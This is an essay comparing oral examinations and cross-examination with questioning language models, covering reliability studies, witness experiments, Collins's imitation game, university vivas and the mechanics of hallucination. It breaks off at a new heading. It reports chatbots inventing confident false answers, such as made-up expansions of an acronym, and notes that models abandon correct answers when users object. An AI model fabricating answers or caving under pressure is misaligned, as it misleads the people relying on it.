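# Why persistent questioning often fails to expose what a language model does not know

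## What are an oral examiner and a cross-examiner looking for when they keep asking?

In an oral examination, a candidate answers an examiner's questions aloud. In cross-examination, a lawyer questions the other side's witness at a trial. The two practices have different aims, but both depend on probing, which means asking a series of questions, each based on the previous answer, to find where a person's knowledge ends. Someone who does not know the subject can often answer the first question or two, but eventually he falls silent, turns vague, contradicts himself or admits that he does not know. The questioner is looking for these signs that he has run out of answers.

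Language models complicate this. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in conversation. It can give a fluent answer to every further question, meaning one that is well formed, relevant and specific, whether or not it is true. A questioner who waits for it to stumble may therefore never see it happen. How much that matters depends on how good a stumble is as evidence when the one answering is a person, so this section starts with oral examination and cross-examination.

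### The viva

Universities call the oral examination a viva voce, Latin for "with the living voice", or a viva for short. Oral tests dominated assessment at Oxford and Cambridge until at least the eighteenth century, according to *A short guide to oral assessment* (Joughin, 2010). The best-known form today is the thesis defence, in which a panel questions a student on the thesis and its relationship to other work in the field, as described in the University of Melbourne's *Interactive oral assessment*. The University of Hong Kong's *Oral Assessment* describes the aim modestly, saying the candidate should know enough to make it "at least plausible that the dissertation is his own work".

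Besides checking authorship, an examiner can ask a student to elaborate and then, in Joughin's account, ask carefully graduated questions until she reaches the limit of what the student knows. A written exam cannot do that, because the examiner has to choose all the questions before seeing any of the answers. Charles Sturt University's *Viva voce* lists distinguishing superficial from in-depth learning as one of the uses of oral exams. A theology student whom Joughin quotes said that when nobody is going to ask a question, "you can get away with much more 'unknowing'".

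Examiners try not to give away the answer while questioning a candidate. The University of Hong Kong guide allows hints that point a student in the right direction, as long as the assessor does not answer the question. ACER, the Australian Council for Educational Research, objects to leading questions, which seek a different response from the one the candidate gave, and holds that they threaten the validity of the result. An examiner who has supplied the answer can no longer tell whether the candidate knew it.

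### Cross-examination

A cross-examining lawyer routinely asks leading questions. Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, says this practice rests on the belief that confronting witnesses with such questions will reveal weaknesses in their testimony and character. The lawyer is also trying to persuade a jury and win the case for one side. Stryker (1952), in *Cross-Examination*, lists four aims, only some of which concern what the witness knows: to make him modify his assertions, to get something useful out of him, to discredit his testimony by showing that he was mistaken or deceived, and to discredit the man himself.

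The official notes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) are more neutral. They list perception, memory and narration as the factors to weigh in a witness, and treat sincerity, which some writers add as a fourth, as an aspect of those three. A drafting memorandum, the Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, explains perception as whether the witness perceived the event, or otherwise knew the matter, and whether that knowledge was accurate and full. Questions about perception are the part of cross-examination closest to a viva.

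Lawyers have made large claims for cross-examination. John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar of evidence law, called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Epstein searched a database of state and federal cases for that phrase in March 2006 and got 411 hits. But in the same passage, which Stryker reprints, Wigmore concedes that a lawyer may "make the truth appear like falsehood", though he thought proper control could remedy the abuse. The notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence refer to a "belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes faulty testimony.

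### Ignorance, error and lying

A false answer can come from someone who does not know, someone who sincerely believes it, or someone who knows it is false. People often confuse these cases, and further questions work better in some than in others.

Trial lawyers care most about the difference between an honest mistake and a lie. In *The Art of Cross-Examination*, the New York advocate Francis Wellman (1903) argues that the cross-examiner must decide which one he faces before he starts questioning, because the right manner toward a mistaken witness is the wrong one toward a perjurer. He also thought deliberate perjury much rarer than beginners suppose. Williams (1955), in *The Proof of Guilt*, gives mistaken evidence and invented evidence separate chapters. The mistaken witness is hard for any questioner to deal with. Epstein recounts an episode in which seventeen people identified the same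 innocent man as the passer of bad cheques, although he looked nothing like the culprit. A witness like that can keep answering questions because he has a picture in his head to describe, even though it is the wrong picture.

A liar may also have plenty of further answers, since he can build his story around facts he knows. An ignorant person knows little or nothing beyond the first answer, so persistent questioning ought to work best at exposing ignorance. Ignorance is also the relevant target with a language model. We can ask whether there is any knowledge behind a model's answer without first deciding whether a program can lie.

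The signs do not always show which of the three the questioner has found. Wellman tells of a Dr Ranney, an experienced medical witness, who testified that a woman had a disease of the spine and that a famous surgeon's book supported his diagnosis. He gave the author, title and rough date of publication, and said he had checked the book that morning. Counsel produced a copy and asked him to point out the passage. Ranney would not, and the courtroom sat in silence for about three minutes. The book contained no such passage. His silence exposed the lie about what he had read that morning, but it gave only indirect evidence of how much he knew about spines.

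### The signs a questioner reads

Lawyers prize a witness's silence above any other sign. Stryker calls it a "priceless benefit" and recalls the English advocate Erskine, who sat down when a witness could not reply and told him to take all the time he wanted. Lawyers also watch for lesser signs that come earlier, such as a witness moistening his lips, hesitating or changing colour. University examiners look for some of the same things more systematically. Under one sample marking grid in the University of Hong Kong guide, a student who answers questions by repeating parts of the presentation gets only an average mark for knowledge, and one who cannot answer at all gets a poor mark. Students also lose marks for offering opinion where they should have facts, which is one way of retreating to generalities.

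Wellman's own cross-examination of a physician in 1887 shows nearly the whole set. The physician had treated his housekeeper for a broken ankle, a "Potts fracture", and testified that she would be lame for life. Wellman asked when he had last treated such a fracture. The physician replied that he could not disclose his patients' names, though Wellman had not asked for them. He could not give a date, would not like to say whether it was within the past year, could not say about two years, and could not say positively about five. He wanted time to search his memory. At the eighth question he conceded that he could remember no earlier case, except as a student in the hospitals.

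Wellman then handed the physician the bones of a lower leg and asked whether they came from a man or a woman. The physician correctly said a woman, but when Wellman smiled, he changed his answer to a man. He called it a right leg and then a left leg. When asked to attach the foot, he fitted it into the knee joint and confidently announced that it was the left leg, as he had said before. The jury awarded $240, though Wellman had expected about $15,000.

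This is an advocate's story about his own triumph, and the physician later blamed "stage fright". Some of the contradictions are also weaker evidence than others. The physician's first answer about the woman's leg was right, and he dropped it because his questioner looked pleased. This is caving, which means giving up an answer without new evidence because the questioner seems to object, and it reflects nerves at least as much as knowledge. His admission that he had never treated such a fracture in his own practice is much stronger evidence.

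The other signs have innocent causes as well. Charles Sturt University warns that vivas favour students who respond at once over those who are hesitant or think deeply. Joughin worries about the opposite error, that examiners can mistake articulateness for knowledge. A marketing viva in his guide seems almost to encourage this, since knowledge of the subject is one of twelve marking criteria, and appearance, confidence and body language are three of the others. Williams remarks that juries, too, sometimes believe an expert merely because he sounds confident. Many of these signs are failures of delivery, so a speaker whose delivery never fails will not show them.

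### Why the next question should cost a bluffer more

A person who knows a subject answers from a connected body of facts that agree with one another, so she can stay consistent without keeping track of what she has said. A bluffer has to make up each answer to fit the question, his own earlier answers, and whatever the examiner knows. After *n* answers, up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of answers could contradict each other, or three pairs after three answers and forty-five after ten. Most pairs will be unrelated, but the burden still grows faster than the number of questions.

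Memorising does not help for long. The examiner picks each question after hearing the last answer, and a candidate can only prepare for questions he foresees. An expert in a New York poisoning trial ran into this. He had testified that no doctor could tell a morphine coma from the coma of kidney disease, and said he relied very largely on his own experience. Counsel left the medicine alone at first and asked about the experience. The witness recalled a case eight or ten years back, another about fifteen years back and a third twenty years back, and only one of them, it turned out, was a death from morphine. Each answer left him less room for the next. (Wellman admits that he abridged the exchange and gave it partly from memory.)

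All of this assumes that inventing an answer takes effort, that people lose track of what they invented, and that they mind being caught. These are facts about people and may not hold for a language model.

### A definition, a case, a counterexample

Suppose an economics student has memorised that a public good is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep out those who do not pay). When the examiner asks for the definition, he recites it word for word. When she asks for an example, he says street lighting, because the textbook gave it on the same page. So far, his answers look just like those of a student who understands.

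Now she asks for a counterexample: something else that the town council pays for and that is not a public good. He hesitates. He offers the public swimming pool, then takes it back, since the pool is public. He repeats the definition. All along he has been hearing "public" as "paid for by the public", and he could recite the sentence perfectly without noticing. This is where he stops. Had he got past it, she would have asked for a consequence: what happens to a firm that puts up the lamps itself and sends every household a bill? (Many households refuse to pay, since the light reaches them anyway, and the firm probably puts up too few lamps.)

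At the step where the student stops, a language model could correctly reply that the swimming pool is a counterexample, because the attendant can turn away anyone without a ticket and, on a hot day, each swimmer leaves less room for the next. It could also reply that the town's flood wall is a counterexample, because the council can withhold protection from any household behind the wall that has not paid. That is false, since a wall that keeps the river off one house also keeps it off the neighbours. Both replies name a case, apply the definition and give a reason without a pause, so an examiner listening for hesitation will accept both unless she also knows the economics.

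### What a language model is, and some terms

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions. The model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. This produces many true statements because the training text contains many. But nothing in the procedure requires the model to check a statement against the facts.

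A hallucination is a specific claim that a model states as fact without support in its knowledge or its sources. An invented reference is the standard example. Dr Ranney's passage in the surgeon's book has the same form, though his was presumably deliberate. Abstention is declining to answer because one does not know. The knowledge boundary separates the questions a model can answer reliably from those it cannot. A model that abstained on exactly the questions it could not answer reliably would need very little probing.

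Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often their answers are right. If a well-calibrated speaker gives a hundred answers with 80 per cent confidence in each, about eighty are right. A speaker can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gives even odds on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has no idea how the coin will land. The physician who had just put a foot into a knee joint, and was sure about the leg, lacked both knowledge and calibration at that moment.

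### Turing's viva

The British mathematician Alan Turing compared questioning a machine to an oral exam in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Professor Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use a version of this game, called a viva voce, to find out whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

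Turing then made up an oral exam for a machine that writes sonnets. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then gets the witness to agree that Mr Pickwick reminds people of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness objects that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep up answers as "satisfactory and sustained" as these, Jefferson would no longer call it an easy contrivance.

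Each question in Turing's sonnet dialogue builds on the answer before it, so this is probing in the full sense. But the interrogator can judge each reply immediately, by how it sounds and by common sense, without looking anything up. This works for a sonnet because a reply that sounds apt usually is apt, but a date or a drug dose can sound right and be wrong. An examiner who applies Turing's standard to such questions will be judging how the answer sounds. Turing was arguing about thinking, not factual knowledge, so this is more a limit on borrowing his test than a fault in it.

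Turing's sample answers for the imitation game are also less fluent than one might expect. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the player declines, saying he never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, he pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he supposes that a machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

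## How well does persistent questioning expose ignorance in people?

Most stories about brilliant cross-examinations come from the lawyer who won. Researchers have tested questioning more carefully, by comparing the marks different examiners give and by cross-examining people about events whose details the researchers already know. Examining and cross-examination both do worse than their reputations suggest. But few of the experiments measure ignorance directly, and several test questions designed more to unsettle a witness than to find out what he knows.

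### Oral exams depend heavily on who asks

Much of the research on vivas comes from medicine. Davis and Karunathilake reviewed it in *The place of the oral examination in today's assessment systems* and concluded that the traditional oral exam is probably unproven for high-stakes decisions. Most American specialty boards had already dropped it by about 1970, on evidence that it added little.

The main complaint about oral exams is low reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between candidates. The rest is luck, such as which examiner a candidate got and what the examiner happened to ask. Davis and Karunathilake cite Swanson's study of oral exams built on role-played cases. When one examiner took a candidate through four cases, reliability was 0.45, so more than half the variation was luck. It rose to 0.69 when a different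 examiner took each of the four cases, and to 0.82 with eight cases and eight examiners.

The increase in reliability from four examiners to eight is about what statistics would predict. If each of *k* independent judgements has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). A reliability of 0.69 for four examiners implies about 0.36 for each one alone, and eight should then reach 0.82, as they did. One examiner asking about four cases is much less reliable than four examiners asking about one each. He brings the same habits and first impression to every case, so some of his persistent questioning only repeats a judgement he has already made.

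Examiners can also agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. In several of the studies under review, viva marks correlated with candidates' scores on personality tests. In others, a candidate's verbal style and dress influenced the marks. An analysis of the language used in the membership exam for British general practitioners suggested that candidates from ethnic minorities, and those who had trained abroad, may face hidden difficulties. Two surgeons quoted in the review thought that examiners were only deciding whether the student was "fit to join the club" and were not measuring anything.

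The amount of questioning also varies between candidates. Brownlie's *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* cites research on Norwegian secondary schools in which the discussion after a student's presentation lasted from seven to 23 minutes. In a follow-up study, the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50.

Probing means asking some students more questions than others, even if that sounds unfair. A student who reaches the limit of her knowledge at the sixth question does not need a fiftieth. But nobody can tell from the number of questions whether an examiner stopped because he had found the limit, was tired, or liked the student.

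Exam boards have mostly responded by structuring the exam. They give every candidate the same questions on the same clinical case, write down in advance what counts as an acceptable answer, and train the examiners. Structured oral exams reach reliabilities between 0.65 and 0.88, according to figures that Davis and Karunathilake collected. One exam for surgical trainees in Canada, with specified answers and a marking scheme, reached 0.75, and its scores also agreed with the candidates' scores on written and practical tests.

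The more closely an examiner keeps to a list of questions, the more an oral exam resembles a written paper read aloud, and the less he can follow up a weak answer to find where the candidate's knowledge stops. Adding examiners can improve reliability without this problem. For the British general practitioners' exam, researchers estimated that the reliability of the pass/fail decision would rise from 0.7 with a single 20-minute oral to 0.9 with four, each with its own examiner, but this would take four times as much of the examiners' time.

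Some of the poor record is the fault of the examiners, not the method. Three studies between 1966 and 1985 classified the questions examiners asked and found that most called for recall of facts. The earliest, by McGuire, concluded that American specialty boards were testing the ability to "recall isolated fragments of knowledge rapidly and under stress", and that candidates rarely gave evidence for their answers. A written test can check recall more cheaply. Davis and Karunathilake think vivas can explore understanding but are underused for that purpose, and their evidence fits that reading. Because so few examiners seem to have probed, it is hard to say how well probing works in vivas.

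### Witnesses give up right answers too

A witness who changes his story under questioning seems not to have known what happened. Psychologists can test whether such changes reveal ignorance by showing people an event, questioning them about it, and comparing every answer with what took place.

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft and took their accounts. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined each of them using ordinary courtroom technique. The barrister knew that changes to four particular answers would help a fictitious client. Sixteen of the witnesses (73 per cent) changed at least one of the four answers, three (14 per cent) changed three, and none changed all four. The accuracy of their statements fell by 26 per cent overall, and they changed right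 answers as well as wrong ones.

A larger experiment gives a rough idea of how strongly a changed answer suggests that the original was wrong. In it, 151 people watched a sequence of pictures of a woman stealing from a university department and answered twenty yes-or-no questions. Three to five days later they were asked about the same points again, mostly in courtroom phrasing. They changed 53 per cent of their wrong answers and 32 per cent of their right ones, so wrong answers were more likely to change, as lawyers believe. But most of the original answers were right, so people abandoned 724 right answers and only 369 wrong ones. A questioner who took every change as a sign of ignorance would therefore be mistaken about twice as often as he was correct. About a third of the changed answers had originally been wrong, compared with a bit under a quarter of all answers.

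Some of those reversals came from confusion over the wording. People did badly on questions with one or two negatives in them ("Is it not right that the lockers were not blue?") even when they remembered the lockers. Leading questions did little or no harm, though one would expect them to do the most. The people who had been best at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones were the most likely to become more accurate under cross-examination. Such questioning may help witnesses who already have a fair idea of what they know.

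Children do much worse. Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne (2012), in *Disorder in the courtroom*, review a series of experiments, many from their own group. In the best known, five- and six-year-olds went on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them about the trip and included four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, an interviewer followed a script based on real court transcripts and tried to talk each child out of all four answers, right or wrong. The interviewer might say that she did not think the child had tried on handcuffs and that someone had told the child to claim this.

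In that experiment, 85 per cent of the children changed at least one answer, and a third changed all of them. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, so a change gave no information about whether the first answer was right. Their final accuracy was no better than chance, even among children whose first interview had been perfect. Nine- and ten-year-olds did better and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43 per cent of their right answers.

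Zajac and colleagues describe two experiments which suggest that the children remembered the right answers but gave in under cross-examination, much as Wellman's physician did over the leg bone. In one, interviewers cross-examined children within three days of the first interview, and the children did just as badly as after eight months. In the other, an adult who had been on the trip but had not interviewed anyone asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. Language models also give up right answers when a user objects. The children whom teachers rated low on self-confidence and assertiveness did especially badly, whereas memory and intelligence made little difference within the normal range.

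Defenders of cross-examination can fairly reply that a scripted interviewer cannot adapt to what a witness says, and that challenging every answer regardless of its truth is bound to damage some true ones. Zajac and colleagues mention one experiment that used real trial lawyers without a script. The twelve children, aged three to five, had picked up false beliefs from earlier suggestive interviews. Many became accurate under cross-examination, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to settle much.

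The experiments are also limited because all these witnesses had seen the event, so they test whether pressure can dislodge a memory. Someone who never knew the answer may give way more easily or less. The results still show that a change of answer under pressure is weak evidence about knowledge in adults and can be worthless in small children.

### The person listening has to notice

In a courtroom, a lawyer questions witnesses, but the jury decides what their answers mean. A lawyer can get an admission without helping the jury.

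Eyewitnesses who are told they picked the right suspect tend to become more confident, even when they picked the wrong one, which makes accurate and mistaken witnesses hard to tell apart. In one experiment, researchers gave this feedback to some accurate and some mistaken witnesses and recorded their testimony. Under cross-examination, most of the witnesses admitted that the feedback might have influenced some or all of what they remembered. Yet among the 128 people who judged the recordings, those who saw the cross-examination were no better at separating accurate witnesses from mistaken ones than those who had not seen it. The admission probably could not help much, because accurate witnesses had heard the feedback too.

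Austin and Kovera found a more encouraging result with expert witnesses in *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015). Mock jurors often miss the problem when a scientific study has no control group to compare its result with. They were better at noticing it when the cross-examiner's questions explained why a control group matters. The jurors learned at least as much from the questions as from the answers, so the lawyer had to understand the science before asking.

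### Where a further question does help

These results are discouraging, but two lines of research suggest that persistent questioning can expose people's ignorance if it uses the right kind of questions.

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write step-by-step explanations of how some of them work, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell once people had tried to explain, for example, what a zip's slider does to the teeth. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it far stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories.

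This gives an examiner a reason to ask how something works, because the question can expose a gap that the candidate had never noticed. Most people can tell whether they know the capital of Brazil, so asking for it exposes ignorance they already knew about and could have prepared for. The older findings about vivas therefore look worse, since the examiners who asked mainly for recall were using the kind of question that benefits least from being asked aloud.

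The experiment measured what people admitted on a form, with nothing at stake. A student who realizes while answering an examiner that he cannot explain public goods has reason to hide it. The examiner will notice only if the gap shows in his explanation and she knows the mechanism well enough to see that a step is missing.

The second line of research is about lying. Aldert Vrij and colleagues, in *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had, and others had only agreed on a story. The interviewer saw each person separately and began with questions that anyone would expect, such as what they had done there. The liars had prepared for those, and their answers matched about as well as the truthful pairs' did. The interviewer then asked questions the liars were unlikely to have foreseen, about where things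 and people were in the room, and asked each person to draw its layout. The liars' answers to these agreed less with each other. By comparing the answers within each pair, the researchers could classify up to 80 per cent of people correctly, and the drawings worked best.

A liar with a rehearsed story and a student who has memorised a definition are both safe as long as the questioner asks only about what they prepared. The counterexample that defeated the economics student in the earlier illustration was an unanticipated question in this sense. This part of the result applies to ignorance too, but other parts do not. The method needs two people who claim to share the same experience, and a candidate in a viva usually has no partner whose answers the examiner can compare with his. Liars also know what they are hiding and can choose a story that is easy to defend, for instance by describing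 a lunch they really had on a different day, while an ignorant person may have nothing similar to fall back on.

The interviewer in the experiment did not need to know what the restaurant looked like, because two conflicting drawings cannot both be right. A viva lacks this feature, which would be very useful.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

In 1972 Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began studying the physicists who use very sensitive instruments to search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to almost every conference and workshop the physicists held, and talked physics with them over coffee and dinner. He could not do a calculation, help build the instruments or contribute to a paper, but he thought he had learned to talk about the field well enough to make sensible technical judgements.

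Collins calls this ability interactional expertise. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as something people acquire through conversation, without full practical immersion in the work, and tests it with versions of Turing's imitation game. Collins gave an example to Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, and a questioner with normal colour vision, who knew what was going on, could not tell their answers from those of people who see colours.

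Collins then took the test himself, as he recounts in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field each answered them. Nine other specialists received the questions and both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which was which, and the other two chose Collins as the real physicist.

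By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year at most and suspected that his knowledge was fading, so he arranged a second, more elaborate test. A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful, and another asked which kinds of noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold. Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the physicists' department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Several groups of markers then scored the 72 answers in random order, giving each from 1 point ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so each person's total could range from 8 to 32.

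| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with the work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists scored Collins, who could not do physics, only two points below their own colleagues, so the questions barely distinguished him from the physicists. The questions did expose the ignorance of the astronomers, who were professional scientists working down the corridor. The astronomers scored six points below Collins and averaged 2.4 points an answer, just above "unconvincing" and hardly better than the social scientists.

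Markers who knew less about the field were less able to tell the answers apart. The two social scientists with no connection to the field gave everybody between 17 and 20, and would have learned almost nothing from listening to the exam. A general training in physics was not enough either. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties to mark the answers. One gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19. Collins found this puzzling and thought it might reflect differences in style. The other physicist's marks were close to random.

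The most instructive answer was one that Collins got wrong. He believed that the main reason for building a detector underground was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air about, and when he marked the physicists' answers, he thought they were mistaken. After many inquiries, he discovered that his account had been correct a decade earlier. Physicists had since found that the wind matters little and that the serious problem is minute ripples in the ground, which a detector has to be much deeper to avoid. Only someone with up-to-date knowledge could have caught his error, because he was sincerely confident and had once been right, so his manner of answering would not have revealed it.

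Collins had spent decades learning the subject, so this result does not show that a clever talker with no knowledge can fool specialists. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports his view that the test showed a kind of expertise, not a talent for bluffing. The questions did not reach the limit of his knowledge. He says that he could not do a calculation, so a question that required one would presumably have exposed that limit at once.

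The format also helped Collins, because the questions were written in advance and the judges could not follow up on his written answers. A specialist with ten minutes to ask him more about the underground detector might have come closer to exposing him. Even so, the test showed, before anyone could talk to a modern language model, that specialists reading good technical prose can fail to tell whether the writer can do the work.

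### Universities return to the viva

Students can now get language models to write good technical prose for them, so universities have turned back to oral exams. *Trained to stop learning*, published by the higher education policy website Wonkhe, reported in March 2026 that students were handing in work they could not fully explain. A few questions about the work ought to reveal that.

England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, addressed the problem on 11 November 2026 in *Making AI work for students* (2026), a joint report with the sector body Advance HE that draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. According to the report, students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being tested, and software for detecting AI use is unreliable. The regulator expects that secure assessments that keep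 AI out will often be the most effective. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, quote its guidance as listing "vivas (oral examinations)" among the suitable formats.

A viva of this kind mainly checks whether the student wrote the essay, which is easier than finding the limits of what the student knows. The examiner has the essay in front of her and can ask why the student chose a certain source or cut a certain paragraph. Brownlie suggests pairing a written draft with a five-minute conversation like this. She also points out that a student can use AI to rehearse convincing answers, while one who wrote every word can freeze.

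Some developers have used a language model to question students. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes a prototype that reads a student's submission, asks questions an examiner might ask, and judges from the answers whether the work is probably the student's own. A human examiner receives the transcript and makes the final decision. This would make long vivas much cheaper, which matters because the surest way to make them more reliable is to add examiners. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, calls the regulator's basic demand unarguable but notes that most universities have little money to spend on getting their response right.

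Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said that returning to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). Wright and Ji accept oral exams but object that universities are testing a skill they do not teach. Students who grew up debating ideas arrive knowing how an academic conversation goes, and an examiner can mistake that experience for ability. An academic developer at the London School of Economics told Wright and Ji that her colleagues try to distinguish the two, because "what we want to assess is how they think".

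Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, makes this complaint on behalf of students who stammer. About one adult in a hundred stammers, and their long silences come from a difference in how the body produces speech, not from a lack of knowledge. Many marking schemes reward a "prompt and concise response", so these students lose marks for silences that examiners and lawyers have traditionally read as ignorance. An extra 25 per cent of time does not help someone whose speech is blocked. Hurst also opposes excusing these students from oral exams, because that would lower expectations and deprive them of practice.

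He proposes instead that universities remove words such as "unhesitating" from their marking schemes, and that they let students submit recorded talks followed by written questions and answers. The written exchange seems doubtful as a defence against AI, because a student with an afternoon to reply can ask a language model what to say. Examiners would lose very little by changing the marking schemes, because hesitation was never good evidence of ignorance, and they can still ask for a counterexample and give the student as long as necessary to answer.

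## Why does a person run out of answers when a language model does not?

An examiner can wait as long as she likes, and a student who does not know the answer may still have nothing to say. A language model nearly always produces a reply. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude's was "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. All three were wrong, and the last does not even fit the letters. (One right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

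### What invention costs a person

A student bluffing on the same question would have to invent four plausible words with the right initials, then a founding date and a trade to match, and remember them all. While he worked these out, he would fall silent or say "um", and the examiner would notice.

A person also has something to lose by making up answers. In the earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues remark that anyone who goes around fabricating birthdays will soon be embarrassed. They think people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, in "the school of hard knocks".

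These difficulties vary a great deal. The liars in the restaurant experiment had dealt with most of theirs in advance by rehearsing, and Collins had none with his outdated answer about underground detectors, since he believed it. A person who is making things up could always say another grammatical sentence, but he stops because the next one is hard to invent, hard to keep consistent with the rest and dangerous to get wrong.

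### One word at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Since *e* to any power is positive, every token gets some probability, and the probabilities always add up to one. The program can therefore always draw a next token, however obscure the question. It draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

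Almost nothing that makes bluffing hard for a person applies to a language model. A token takes about the same amount of computation whether it belongs to a true date or an invented one, so the model does not slow down where its knowledge runs out. Some newer models take longer because they write out their working before they answer, but the delay is a poor guide to ignorance. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3, told to give only the number, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter first and correctly found one.

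The model also doesn't have to memorise what it has made up, because the text it continues each time it computes a new token includes the whole conversation so far. This makes consistency easier but doesn't guarantee it. And the model has no mark or reputation to lose if the examiner catches it.

"I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other answer, and a model produces it only if training has made it likely. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who appears nowhere in the training text. The model might give "I don't know" a probability of 10 per cent and spread the rest evenly over 365 dates, at about a quarter of one per cent each. "I don't know" is then forty times as probable as any single date, but the model will still give a date nine times out of ten. The reader does not see the probabilities, so that date looks the same as one that had a probability of 99 per cent.

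Kalai and colleagues caution against blaming too much on word-by-word generation. Human speakers also produce one word at a time, and the probability of any text can be written as a product of next-word probabilities. I think they are right, up to a point. Word-by-word generation explains why a model always replies, but we have to look at its training to explain why the reply is a false date more often than an admission of ignorance.

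### Why pretraining produces false statements

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. People tend to write down an answer when they know it and mostly write nothing when they don't, so questions in this text are presumably followed by answers far more often than by "no idea". Kalai and colleagues argue that removing the errors from the text and adding plenty of admissions of ignorance would not be enough to prevent false answers, because producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

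Take all the plausible statements a model could produce, and divide them into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Now set a recognition test. Half the statements in it come from the training text, which the argument generously assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test: it counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

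error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half the test, which gives each one a weight of 1/(2|*E*|). If the model wrongly accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is at least twice that weight. The model can also fail by rejecting valid statements, which means it has assigned them too little probability. Most of the probability they should have received goes to errors instead.

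The two terms subtracted at the end are usually small. For a birthday, *V* contains the right date and "I don't know", and *E* contains 364 wrong dates, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about half a per cent. The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining drives this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that gets a tenth of the test wrong will therefore generate errors about a fifth of the time or more.

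A good model makes few spelling mistakes, on the test or in its own writing, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays do not, so a model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones if that birthday was not in its training data.

### Facts that appear only once

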